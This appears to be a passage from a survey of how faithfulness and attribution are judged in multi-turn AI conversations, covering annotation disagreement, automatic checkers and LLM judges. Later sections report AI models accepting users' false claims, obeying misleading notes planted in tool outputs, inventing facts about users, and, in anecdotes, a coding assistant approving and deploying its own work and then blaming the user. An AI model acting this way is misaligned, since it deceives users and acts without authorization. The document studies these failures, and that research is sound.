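Annotators can also see ambiguity where there is little. In another case from the same paper, the source says that Turkey "insists that the jet ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and the summary changes this to Syrian airspace. Annotators for an earlier dataset had all rejected the summary. The new annotators called it ambiguous because "its" might not mean Turkey's. The earlier verdict seems better, since Turkey is unlikely to have warned a jet to leave another country's airspace.

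Even specialists disagree about whether a sentence is ambiguous. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists looked for ambiguities in meeting summaries that would affect whether anyone could check the summaries. Two experts then reviewed their answers and made the final decision. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous still reached a kappa of only about 0.73, so "ambiguous" labels need the same checks as other labels.

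### Different rules about sources

Two careful annotators can read a reply the same way and still disagree about what they may use to check it. One document in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and had six by 1986. The summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. An annotator who knows that the tournament's winner gets a green jacket may see this as a paraphrase, while another may see a claim that the document doesn't contain.

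The paper objects that the "generic hearer" in the AIS definition hides this difference, because real annotators know different things. It uses a separate label, "out-dependent", for sentences that the document implies only when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for the missing knowledge, so they couldn't rely on a feeling that something was common sense.

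About 9% of the sentences were out-dependent, meaning they were supported only with outside knowledge, and about 15% were unsupported even with it. The unsupported rate is therefore about 15% if annotators may use outside knowledge and about 24% if they may not. A team that doesn't specify which rule applies will get a figure in between, depending on what its annotators know.

Annotators can unanimously accept a claim that the document doesn't support. In the earlier dataset, every annotator accepted a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the document says only that it was the prize's 46th year. They may have known the date or assumed it was right.

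In conversations, annotators must also agree on whether earlier turns count as sources. In the warranty example, they would disagree about whether the claim about the laptop's coverage is supported if some accepted the user's word for the purchase date and others accepted only the policy. More training in close reading won't resolve this disagreement.

Disagreement about whether to judge support or truth is of the same kind. For the short answers that Valjakka and colleagues studied, the two criteria lead to different judgments only when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. If a team's annotators disagree mostly about such answers, the instructions are probably at fault.

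### Which disagreements to settle and which to report

Training can prevent many of annotators' simple mistakes and some of their charitable readings. Annotators can practise on difficult cases, point to the passage that supports each verdict, and look again when a colleague disagrees. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* also used five language models to judge the sentences that annotators had given an ordinary label, and the annotators reviewed any label that at least one model disagreed with. The models didn't overrule the annotators, which matters because a model can misjudge the same sentence for different reasons.

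Researchers should settle the rules about sources before annotation begins. If they let annotators choose the rules and then take a majority vote, the result partly measures which rule most annotators prefer. When two rules are both reasonable, a dataset can record a label under each. The claim about the laptop would then be labeled "unsupported by the policy alone" and "supported by the policy and the user's date", which is more useful than a two-to-one vote for either.

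The remaining disagreement comes mostly from ambiguous language, along with some borderline inferences on which careful readers differ. In these cases, researchers should report the spread of judgments, because a single label hides it. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that later studies could separate unanimous cases from those that may be inherently ambiguous. In their data, all five annotators rejected a reply about the band The Verve that only repeated an earlier turn of the conversation, while the reply about Ann Veneman failed by three votes to two. Both replies have the same majority label, but a checker that accepts the first is clearly wrong, while one that accepts the second matches the judgment of two of the five annotators.

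Three annotators give only a very rough measure of disagreement. If only one reader in ten would reject a reply, three annotators would still split on it about 27% of the time, so one dissenting vote is weak evidence of ambiguity. A sensible approach is to collect a few labels for every reply, then ask more people about the replies that divide the first group and have them write down their reasons. Those reasons would show whether the dissenter found a second reading, applied a different rule or missed a line in the document.

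## How well do automatic checkers follow a conversation?

Most automatic checkers compare one reply with one piece of evidence and ignore the rest of the conversation. Some newer ones read the earlier turns to work out what a reply claims, and keep a record of what the assistant has said. Reading the earlier turns makes their verdicts more accurate, but the record has helped less, and these checkers still miss many cases where an assistant contradicts itself.

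### Shared words, entailment and questions

The oldest checkers count the words and phrases that a reply shares with the evidence. BLEU and ROUGE, two standard scores from research on translation and summarization, work this way. They can score an unsupported reply above a supported one. If the evidence is "Wonderwall Music came out in November 1968", the unsupported reply "Wonderwall Music came out in July 1968" differs from it by one word, while the supported reply "The album appeared late that year" shares almost no words with it.

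Similarity scores such as BERTScore compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They give high scores to some paraphrases, but also to two sentences that differ only in the month. Entailment models come closer to the "according to" test.

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) uses questions to check a reply against evidence. The program takes a detail from the reply, such as "July 1968", and writes a question with that answer, such as "When did Wonderwall Music come out?" It then answers the question from the evidence. An entailment model compares the two answers, so they don't have to use the same words. On three sets of dialogue replies, the program's scores matched human judgments better than the other metrics tested.

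### BEGIN's test of eight metrics

In 2022, Dziri and colleagues tested eight metrics from these families on the roughly 11,000 replies in BEGIN's test set. They grouped the replies by how much each one copied from its evidence, measured by the average length of the copied stretches.

Every metric gave higher scores to copying, and on average, unsupported replies that copied long stretches scored higher than supported replies that paraphrased. Only Q² clearly separated supported from unsupported replies when both were paraphrases. The word-overlap and similarity scores also tended to be lower for generic replies, such as "I don't know about that", than for unsupported ones, so a developer who relied on them could choose a system that makes things up over one that admits ignorance.

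The entailment models had to choose between "supported", "unsupported" and "generic". The best one, trained on 8,000 examples that Dziri and colleagues built for the purpose, reached a macro-F1 of 45.9%. The same model trained on MNLI, a general collection of entailment examples, reached 34.6%. Always answering "unsupported" would score about 27%.

The 34.6% is partly due to how the test converted the labels. Entailment models usually choose between "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral", and Dziri and colleagues treated "neutral" as "generic". But "neutral" is also the correct label for a reply that adds information the evidence doesn't contain, which is the most common kind of unsupported reply. So even a perfect entailment model would have been marked wrong on many of these replies. The purpose-built examples may have taught the models to look for shared words, because human replies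 counted as supported examples only if at least a quarter of their words appeared in the evidence.

The metrics also did worse with longer evidence. They gave supported and unsupported replies nearly the same scores on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, which have much longer evidence than Wizard of Wikipedia. One entailment model's F1 on supported replies was ten points lower for TopicalChat than for Wizard of Wikipedia. Length may not be the only cause, since the three datasets also differ in subject and style.

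The models in this test are small and old, but newer checkers often take the same inputs. *FaithLens* (2025) describes a checker trained to explain its verdicts, with rewards for explanations that help a weaker model reach the right verdict. The checker still takes one document and one claim, so in a conversation something else must first turn a reply like "yes, he was 25" into a claim that makes sense on its own.

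### VISTA step by step

The checker in *VISTA* includes that first stage. It uses a language model throughout, but gives it a series of small tasks instead of asking for one verdict on the whole reply:

1. **Extract the claims.** The model reads the earlier turns and lists every claim in the new reply, with names in place of pronouns. It must include presuppositions, so "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields one claim about embroidery and another about the speaker. It works on the whole reply, because splitting replies into sentences first made it miss implied claims.
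2. **Verify each claim.** The model compares the claim with the evidence document and with a store of claims from earlier turns, then answers "verified" or "unverifiable". It doesn't see the conversation at this step.
3. **Classify the unverifiable claims.** Each one is contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (an opinion or personal experience, for example) or an abstention.
4. **Update the store.** Verified claims go into it, and so do out-of-scope claims.

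In a FaithDial conversation about the Chainsmokers, an American music duo, one reply says that "the EDM-pop duo achieved a breakthrough with their 2014 song #Selfie". The earlier turns identify the duo, so step 1 rewrites the main claim as "The Chainsmokers achieved a breakthrough with their 2014 song #Selfie". The document supports this claim, so it passes step 2 and goes into the store. FaithDial's original annotation marked the reply as unsupported, probably because the reply doesn't name the duo.

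### Accuracy on four datasets

*VISTA* compares this procedure with two others. FActScore, a 2023 method, also splits text into claims, but it checks them against the document without using the conversation. The LLM judge receives the conversation, the document and the reply together and gives a single verdict. The table shows how often each method agreed with the datasets' labels when it used GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model.

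| Dataset | GPT-5: VISTA | GPT-5: FActScore | GPT-5: judge | DeepSeek-V3: VISTA | DeepSeek-V3: FActScore | DeepSeek-V3: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIS | 60.2% | 59.2% | 57.4% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 53.2% |
| BEGIN | 87.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 84.6% | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| FaithDial | 79.5% | 67.0% | 64.7% | 81.7% | 63.8% | 55.5% |
| FADE | 63.4% | 59.9% | 59.5% | 65.3% | 57.8% | 62.1% |

The gains are large on BEGIN and FaithDial, but small on AIS. *VISTA* marks the AIS gains over FActScore as statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-7B in its main results, but the detailed tests in its appendix show that neither gain is significant. GPT-5's AIS gain isn't significant either. With Llama 3.1 70B, the plain judge was slightly ahead on both BEGIN and FaithDial, but not significantly.

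Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, since *VISTA*'s annotators changed about a quarter of the verdicts they rechecked. Measured against the new labels, VISTA's accuracy on whole replies was 92.5% with both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. By comparison, a checker that always answered "unsupported" would have scored 83.3%, because the annotators had found 189 of the 227 replies unsupported. With Llama 3.1 70B, VISTA scored only 79.7%.

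The comparison also puts the LLM judge at a disadvantage. The four datasets generally treat opinions and personal remarks as unsupported, and so does the scoring. According to *VISTA*, the judge was instructed to do the same, but the prompt in the paper's appendix asks only whether every factual statement has support. A judge that followed this prompt would pass "I love surfing" and be marked wrong. Valjakka and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between judges' prompts and benchmark labels.

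### What the earlier turns contribute

To find out which parts of the procedure matter, *VISTA* removed them one at a time, using DeepSeek-V3 on FaithDial.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full procedure | 81.70% |
| No store during verification | 81.74% |
| No earlier turns during extraction, and no store | 77.24% |
| No worked examples in the prompts | 70.17% |

Removing the store changed accuracy by the equivalent of one reply in 2,229. Removing the earlier turns as well lowered it by the equivalent of about 100 replies. The conversation therefore helped by showing what the replies meant, as in the Chainsmokers example, not by supplying evidence for them.

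FaithDial's labels follow rule A (documents only), so if the checker used the store to accept a remark about the user's penicillin allergy, that would count as a mistake. The result therefore doesn't show that a store is useless. A fair test would need labels that count what users say about themselves as support.

Following the conversation also explains only part of VISTA's lead over FActScore. VISTA still scored 77.24% without any earlier turns, while FActScore scored 63.8% with the same model. The worked examples had a larger effect. FActScore also had examples, but VISTA's came from dialogues and included greetings, recommendations and admissions of ignorance. The LLM judge had no examples, so its results may understate what a better prompt could achieve.

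### What gets into the store

VISTA's store keeps both supported claims and out-of-scope claims, which by definition nobody has verified, and the instructions for step 2 allow the model to accept a claim based on the store's contents. A store that kept only supported claims would implement the narrower version of rule D.

Suppose an assistant says at turn 2 that it has seen the Mona Lisa. VISTA treats this claim as out of scope, so it adds the claim to the store. If the assistant says at turn 8, "When I saw the Mona Lisa, the room was crowded", step 1 extracts the claim that it has seen the painting, and step 2 finds that claim in the store. The checker can then mark the claim as verified only because the assistant repeated it, even though it was unverifiable at turn 2.

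Classification errors make this worse by letting ordinary factual claims into the store. Of the 213 claims that annotators labelled as lacking evidence, GPT-5 marked 41 as verified and 20 as out of scope. Under VISTA's rules, all 61 (29%) would go into the store. For Mistral-7B, the figure is 197 (92%).

Personal statements are worth recording because later statements may contradict them. If an assistant playing a character says that it has a brother, the checker needs a record of this to catch the error if the character later claims to be an only child. A safer design would keep two lists, one of claims that can support later claims and one of claims used only to detect contradictions.

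### Why splitting a reply hides contradictions

*VISTA* tested how well the procedure finds contradictions in 500 conversations without documents. In half of them, a speaker contradicts one of their own earlier turns. *VISTA* also tested the same models as judges that read the whole conversation and answered only whether the last turn contradicted an earlier one. The table gives the models' F1 scores for finding contradictions.

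| Model | Inside VISTA | As a judge of the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 67.0 |

GPT-5 found 86.8% of the contradictions when used as a judge but only 15.2% when used inside VISTA. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0, but it answered "yes" to nearly everything, and always answering "yes" would score 66.7.

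*VISTA* gives an example of how extraction can go wrong. Step 1 produces the claim that the assistant's brother lives out of town from one turn, and the claim that the assistant's brother lives in the city from another. The two claims are compatible on their own, because the assistant might have two brothers, but someone who had followed the conversation would know that both sentences were about the same brother. Extraction can therefore produce claims that seem to stand alone but lose the information that connects them.

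This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o did almost as well inside VISTA as outside it. *VISTA* suggests that the narrow tasks led the reasoning models to overthink. The rules for the store may also have contributed. An earlier factual claim goes into the store only if step 2 verified it, but these conversations had no documents to verify it with. If the model then labelled the claim "lacking evidence", the checker would discard it and have nothing to compare with the later claim. The prompt for step 3 is also confusing, because the model must use the store to look for contradictions, but the prompt defines a contradicted claim as one that the reference text contradicts.

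Splitting a reply into claims can also miss what the reply does as a whole. In another test, a user asks for the social media passwords of everyone aged 20 to 25 in London, and the assistant refuses. VISTA extracted nine claims from the reply, including that sharing passwords violates privacy, but left out the refusal, so it had no claim to label as an abstention. VISTA still classified 90.6% of 500 replies correctly as abstentions or answers.

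As a remedy, *VISTA* adds an optional final step in which a judge reads the whole conversation and looks only for contradictions. This seems sensible, given how well GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did as judges. The model could also see the full conversation during verification, but early experiments suggested that longer prompts made its verdicts more variable.

### Checking with a graph

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) looks for contradictions without using a language model to judge them. A small model extracts facts from each turn in the form (subject, relation, object), such as (skipping breakfast, slows, metabolism). A program adds these to a graph, with subjects and objects as points and relations as labelled links. Each link also records the turn it came from and whether the relation can have several values at once. A person can have several hobbies, for example, but only one birthplace.

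When a new fact arrives, fixed rules compare it with older facts about the same thing. The rules run in order, and the first that applies sets a confidence c between 0 and 1. Some examples are:

- one relation contains a negation and the other doesn't, while the objects are similar (c = 0.95);
- the relations are listed opposites, such as "increases" and "decreases" (c = 0.88);
- the relations are similar but the numbers differ (c = 0.92).

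The logic score for a turn is 1 minus the highest c that the rules find. The program combines it with scores for relevance to the user's question and for consistency, which here means how well new information connects to earlier turns. In most conversations the formula is

quality = 0.5 × relevance + 0.2 × consistency + 0.3 × logic.

In Shil and Samui's main example, the assistant says at turn 1 that skipping breakfast slows metabolism, and at turn 4 that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The program treats "metabolism" and "metabolic rate" as similar and detects the negation, so the logic score is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The formula gives a quality of 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615, which would pass, but another rule caps the quality at 0.40 whenever the logic score is below 0.60. The program also reports which two facts conflict, so a person can check the verdict.

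Unlike VISTA, this approach would attach both sentences to a single point for "the assistant's brother", so the rules could flag that he lives in two places. But it might raise a false alarm if the assistant really had two brothers. The program also merges different names for the same thing. Without this step, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.74 to 0.67.

The program is also meant to distinguish contradictions from changes of plan. If a user asks the assistant to change a slogan, the program ignores the old slogan when it checks the new one. It detects such requests by words like "change", "replace" and "instead", so it might miss a request like "Actually, I'd rather have salmon".

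Shil and Samui compared their program's scores with human ratings of whole conversations, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly. On a benchmark of long conversations, the correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.61 for a GPT-4o judge given the full history. The instructions to the human raters stressed long-range consistency and the severity of contradictions, which the program measures. The judge gave an overall rating from 1 to 5, and its prompt mentioned contradictions only briefly.

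The average F1 for detecting specific problems was 79.8 for the graph and 60.4 for the same judge, but this comparison deserves little weight. The test has only six conversations, which Shil and Samui wrote to exercise particular rules. In one, the supposed conflict is between "I wash dirty dishes" and "I sweep the kitchen floor", which most people would consider compatible. GPT-4o is also an old model, and GPT-5 was much better at finding contradictions in *VISTA*'s test.

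The main example raises another doubt. At turn 3 the assistant says that carbohydrates are the preferred fuel source. This contradicts nothing, yet the program gives the turn a logic score of 0.55. Shil and Samui write that the turn passes, but their own rule caps its quality at 0.40, so it should fail.

Scoring 1,000 turns with the graph cost $0.71, against $27.10 for the GPT-4o judge with full history, and the same extracted facts always produce the same score. But the program checks only whether a conversation is consistent with itself, so it can't replace a check against the evidence. An assistant that says at every turn that collection is free will get a perfect logic score, even if the shop's policy is to charge for it.

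### Counting only contradictions

The same limitation can affect scores that are supposed to measure support. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used GPT-4o-mini both to answer 250 biomedical questions and to score the answers with DeepEval, a widely used evaluation toolkit. The average faithfulness score was between 0.893 and 0.902 for each of five search methods, but rose to 0.978 when the model answered without any retrieved passages.

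The score rose because DeepEval's faithfulness metric checks for claims that contradict the supplied text, and there can be none when no text is supplied. The answers were poor, and their average score for relevance to the question fell from about 0.7 to 0.287. Bal and Puhan recognize the 0.978 as an artefact and warn against interpreting faithfulness scores on their own.

These were single questions, but the problem would be at least as serious in conversations. *VISTA*'s annotators labelled 213 claims as lacking evidence and only eight as contradicted, so a metric that counted only contradictions would have missed 96% of those errors.

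### Judges that change their verdicts

An LLM judge can also give different verdicts on the same reply and evidence. Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026), in *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*, tested this with single questions about aerospace software requirements. They gave GPT-5.4 the same 300 answers and source passages twice on the same day, and it reversed 12% of its verdicts on whether the passages supported the answers.

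When Akarsu and colleagues repeated the test eleven weeks later, GPT-5.4 agreed with its earlier verdicts only 56% of the time. Corrected for chance, that is a kappa of 0.14, compared with 0.76 between runs on the same day. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself about half the time, which is no better than chance. Both judges had become more lenient, and the share of answers that GPT-4.1 accepted had risen by 41 percentage points. The cause is unclear. The researchers rule out ordinary random variation, and they had specified dated versions of both models, which are meant to stay the same.

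The two judges also agreed with each other only at chance level on 600 answers to questions based on Wikipedia. GPT-4.1 accepted 88% of the answers and GPT-5.4 accepted 47%, so the choice of judge could affect a score more than the choice of system being tested.

Other studies are less alarming. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score the same samples ten times, and its average scores hardly changed. The scores were stable enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, but they varied by about as much as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. Averages can stay steady while individual verdicts change if the changes go in both directions and partly cancel out, but in Akarsu and colleagues' test they mostly went towards leniency.

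Narrow questions seem to produce more agreement. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) had three different models judge whether replies in long dialogues followed constraints stated earlier, and the models agreed with a kappa of 0.89. It is usually easier to determine whether a reply obeys a stated rule than whether a set of long passages supports every claim in it.

The wording of the request matters too. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges the same requests in different words and compared the results with how often each judge agreed with itself when the wording stayed the same. This baseline separates disagreement caused by the new wording from disagreement that would have happened anyway. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks.

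*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats repeatability and bias as separate questions because a judge can repeat its verdict every time and still be wrong. Repeating a test can reveal unstable verdicts, but only a comparison with human labels can show that a judge is consistently wrong. Anyone who uses a judge to compare two systems should run it on both in the same period, with the same prompt and model version. They should also have it judge the same set of human-labelled replies each time, so that they don't mistake a change in the judge for a change in the systems.

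## How do models treat what the user has said?

A model can accept a user's false claim, credit the user with something they never said, or mistake its own words for the user's. The resulting replies can seem to follow from the conversation, and checkers that compare replies only with documents are poorly suited to catching these errors.

### Accepting a false claim

Lachenmaier and colleagues tested how often models go along with false claims hidden in questions. They took 38 political claims from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice website where parties record whether they agree with each claim. This gave them verified positions for four parties on subjects such as border controls and the euro.

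One loaded question asks whether voters resented that the far-right AfD did not support permanent border controls between EU states. The AfD does support them, but Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, replied that there were signs that many voters were angry about the party's opposition.

The researchers asked 882 loaded questions in German, along with 294 direct ones such as "Is it true that the AfD is in favour of this?" The correct answer was "yes" for half of the direct questions and "no" for the rest. Each of three models answered every question three times, and seven annotators read the replies to the loaded questions. A reply counted as a rejection if it corrected the false claim or acknowledged that the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

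| Model | Accepted the false claim | Unclear | Rejected it | Direct questions correct when the answer was "yes" | Direct questions correct when the answer was "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% | 52.7% | 50.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% | 80.1% | 43.1% |

Ignorance explains some of these results, since Llama 3 8B did little better than guessing on the direct questions. It can't fully explain GPT-4o's results, because on claims where GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the falsehood in all three replies to a loaded question only 53% of the time. GPT-4o and Mistral 7B also did much better on direct questions when the right answer was "yes", so a tendency to agree seems to be part of the problem. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this tendency to the way people avoid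 contradicting one another to save face.

The study's rejections are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't analyse the replies they collected to loaded questions whose assumptions were true. A model that objected to every question would therefore have got a perfect score. GPT-4o may have objected to some questions regardless of whether their assumptions were true. It rejected false claims about the AfD more readily than those about other parties, even when its direct answers showed little knowledge of the AfD's position. The models date from spring 2024. Each question was also asked on its own, so the results don't show what happens when a false claim comes up again later in a conversation.

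### Misleading users and misleading tools

A false statement can also change what a model does. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (Waqas, Golthi and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at EACL in March 2026, used 197 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. In these tasks, a model calls functions over several user turns, and its score depends on the final state of a simulated environment.

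In some runs, the user's turn contained an added sentence that wrongly recommended a function. In others, a tool's output contained an added note that stated a policy contrary to what the user wanted. For example, if a user asked for a copy of a file, the added sentence might say that the "move" function will make a copy, while the note might say that company policy is to move files and never copy them.

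A model counted as complying if it called the suggested function at least once in that turn. On average, the 11 models complied with 36.3% of confident statements from users, 27.7% of hedged ones and 27.8% of the notes from tools. These rates may include some calls that the models would have made anyway.

On average, models followed confident users more often than notes from tools, but this may not mean they trust users more, because the two tests weren't equivalent. The users' statements covered three kinds of turn, while the notes covered only turns with many functions that change data. A note also appeared only if the model called a particular tool at the right moment. The published rates cover all 197 tasks, so runs in which the note never appeared probably counted as non-compliance. Even so, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 14B followed the notes more often than confident users.

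A model can follow the note and still complete the task correctly. In tasks that a model completed correctly both with and without the note, it followed the note 14.5% of the time on average. In tasks that it completed correctly only without the note, it followed the note 57.1% of the time, so many of these failures happened without the model following it.

The false statements in this study were about which function to use, so the study doesn't measure how often models repeat false facts. It matters for attribution because it shows that a model can act on an unsupported statement without ever repeating it, which a checker that reads only the final reply would miss.

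### Unsupported beliefs over twelve turns

Both of these studies looked at what follows a single misleading statement. In longer conversations, a user may return to the same unsupported belief many times, and a model that keeps agreeing could strengthen it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues studied this problem in *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, a small pilot with nine invented users. Each user had three 12-turn conversations, for 27 in total. The model received "periodic grounding" prompts in one conversation, was given a safety persona once in another, and received neither in the third.

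Two OpenAI models scored how much each conversation confirmed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). It did no better than the one-time persona, and the two scores differed by 0.03 points.

The effect was consistent, since nine pairs can give a p-value of 0.0078 only if at least eight of the differences went the same way. But we can't conclude much about real users from nine invented ones. The judges may also have picked up clues about which conversations had an intervention. Although the researchers hid the prompts from them, a simple program could guess the condition from the assistant's style 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Since each conversation got a single score, the pilot can't show whether the model's agreement grew from turn to turn.

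The website of ICML, a machine learning conference, has the same abstract by the same four people under another title, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. Both entries report the same pilot, so the second is not a replication.

Users can also be wrong about the conversation itself. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions like "Do you remember when I told you about..." that refer to things the user never said. A model that answers as if it remembers has accepted a false claim and then has a false record of what the user told it. Unlike a claim about a political party, a claim about the conversation is easy to check, because the earlier turns show what the user said.

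### Inventing facts about the user

A model may also invent such things without prompting from the user. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called MirageBench, which gives models three facts about each of 150 invented people. One person is a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend, and has a cat called Pixel that knocked over a cup of coffee. The models then do six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home.

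Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't one of the 12 models tested, split the responses into 143,616 claims about the users and gave each claim one of four labels. Sun and colleagues count two of the labels as acceptable and the other two as "over-inference", meaning unsupported.

| Label | Basis for the claim | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user said it | The user enjoys rock climbing | 25.9% |
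| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the user said | A user who was watching anime at 4am might be a night owl | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | What people assume about a group | A software engineer's apartment has a modern design | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | None | The climber with a cat wants to meet someone who shares a "passion for adventure" | 31.1% |

The share of unsupported claims ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on whether a claim was unsupported in 95.0% of cases. There was only one annotator, so it is unknown how often two people would agree. Some of the boundaries between labels also look debatable. For example, one late night is weak evidence that somebody is a night owl, and a stricter reader might have called that claim unsupported.

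The rates reflect the tasks more than everyday conversation. When the task was to describe the user's home, 57.8% of the claims were unsupported, compared with 27.0% when the task was to choose a gift. Someone who asks a model what it thinks their home looks like is inviting it to guess. The instructions also told the models to be "specific and personalized", and the prompt for a letter of recommendation told them to make it convincing, which is hard to do for a stranger without inventing achievements.

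The scoring raises the rates further because the judge treated only the three facts as evidence and ignored the user's request. If a user asked for a weekend itinerary and the model mentioned that the user was planning a trip, the judge counted the claim as unsupported. In a real conversation, the request is one of the user's turns, so it supports the claim.

MirageBench also doesn't distinguish "your apartment has a modern design" from "you told me that your apartment has a modern design", so its 41.6% average isn't the rate at which models falsely claim that a user said something.

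A model's guess about the user becomes more like a misquotation if the model saves it and later treats it as fact. In a pilot with two invented users, models updated a memory of the user after each of eight messages. GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first message and 125 after the eighth. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because a later message contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept the note "urban professional lifestyle" for someone who later described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the instructions partly explain the growth.

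The models could distinguish facts from guesses when the task required it. When asked to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts, they made errors in only 0.7% to 4.6% of their claims. This suggests that much of what the models invent comes from trying to satisfy the request rather than from misunderstanding the user.

Asking a model to audit its own reply is a less reliable fix. Qwen3-8B labelled only 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, although the judge labelled a higher share of claims as unsupported for Qwen3-8B than for any other model. Across the 12 models, self-reported and judged rates had a rank correlation of −0.60 (95% interval −0.90 to 0.06), so the true correlation could be close to zero. Self-audits did help identify a model's worst replies, though their accuracy varied a lot between models. A developer could use an audit to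 decide which replies to review, but not to decide which model makes the fewest unsupported claims.

### Taking its own words for the user's

In a January 2026 blog post, *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer described asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to preview an article and list its five worst typos. It listed them, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude Code insisted that he had written the message.

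In his other example, the assistant asked whether to repeat a flight search. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, saying that the results were enough and that he would look up the missing routes himself.

In April, Dwyer (2026) collected two more cases in *Claude mixes up who said what*. One came from a Reddit user whose assistant wrote an instruction to "tear down" a powerful server and later attributed it to the user. In the other, the assistant asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

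These anecdotes show that the confusion can happen, but nobody counted the conversations in which it didn't. People are also more likely to notice and share cases in which an assistant gives itself permission to do something harmful.

Dwyer first blamed the harness, the software that passes messages between the user, the model and its tools. If the harness had labelled the model's internal text as a user message, the model would have correctly read an incorrect record. After the April post spread, he added that readers had reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. Some had noticed that the confusion tended to appear as a conversation approached the limit of what the model could read at once. That would fit an error by the model. Someone with access to the raw input could distinguish between the two explanations by checking the disputed message's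 label, but a screenshot of the conversation isn't enough to do so.

### Do models recognise their own words?

Experiments show that models can make this mistake even when nothing is wrong with the labels. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a psychological test of whether people remember if they saw something or imagined it. The model sees pairs of related words. For half of the pairs, the user supplies both words and the model copies the second. For the other half, the user supplies only the first and the model generates the second. The model must then identify whether each second word came from the user or from itself.

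The model writes the second word in both cases, so finding it in an assistant turn doesn't show whether the user said it too. The model also has to check the user's turn. The same problem comes up in ordinary conversations whenever an assistant repeats something the user said.

Six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families were tested. In the first experiment, the question about a word came right after the word, and every model correctly identified all of its own words. Some models did worse on the user's words. When the steps were spread over several turns, the smallest Gemma model correctly identified only 47.9% of the user's words, which is no better than guessing.

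In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before the questions began. The table gives the average results for all six models.

| Condition | User's words correct | Model's own words correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| Feedback after each answer | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Without feedback, the models attributed most of their own words to the user. People make errors in the same direction on similar tests. Most of the models did this because they tended to answer "external" for any word, and they could barely distinguish their own words from the user's. One version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all its own words to the outside source in 376 of 400 conversations. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception and could distinguish its own words from the user's fairly well.

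Feedback didn't improve the models' overall accuracy, as the last column shows. It only made them answer "external" less often, which made the problem with their own words look fixed. After feedback, the smallest Gemma model systematically reversed its answers. In the delayed test, the models' stated confidence didn't predict whether an answer was right.

The main doubt is whether the pairs were still in the models' context. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length, which limits how much of a conversation a model can process, at their software's default. If some conversations exceeded that limit, the earliest turns would have dropped out and the models would have had to guess. Isolated words are also harder to attribute than a sentence like "please deploy". The largest commercial models may do better than these six.

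Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, removed memory from the test. They put the same short passage into a conversation as an assistant message, a user message or a system message, then asked the model who had written the message before the question. Only the label and its accompanying formatting differed. Seven of 25 open models said "you" noticeably more often when the message carried the assistant label. The passage opened the conversation, where an assistant message would not normally appear. But even when it followed a request from the user, only five of the 17 models tested recognised it.

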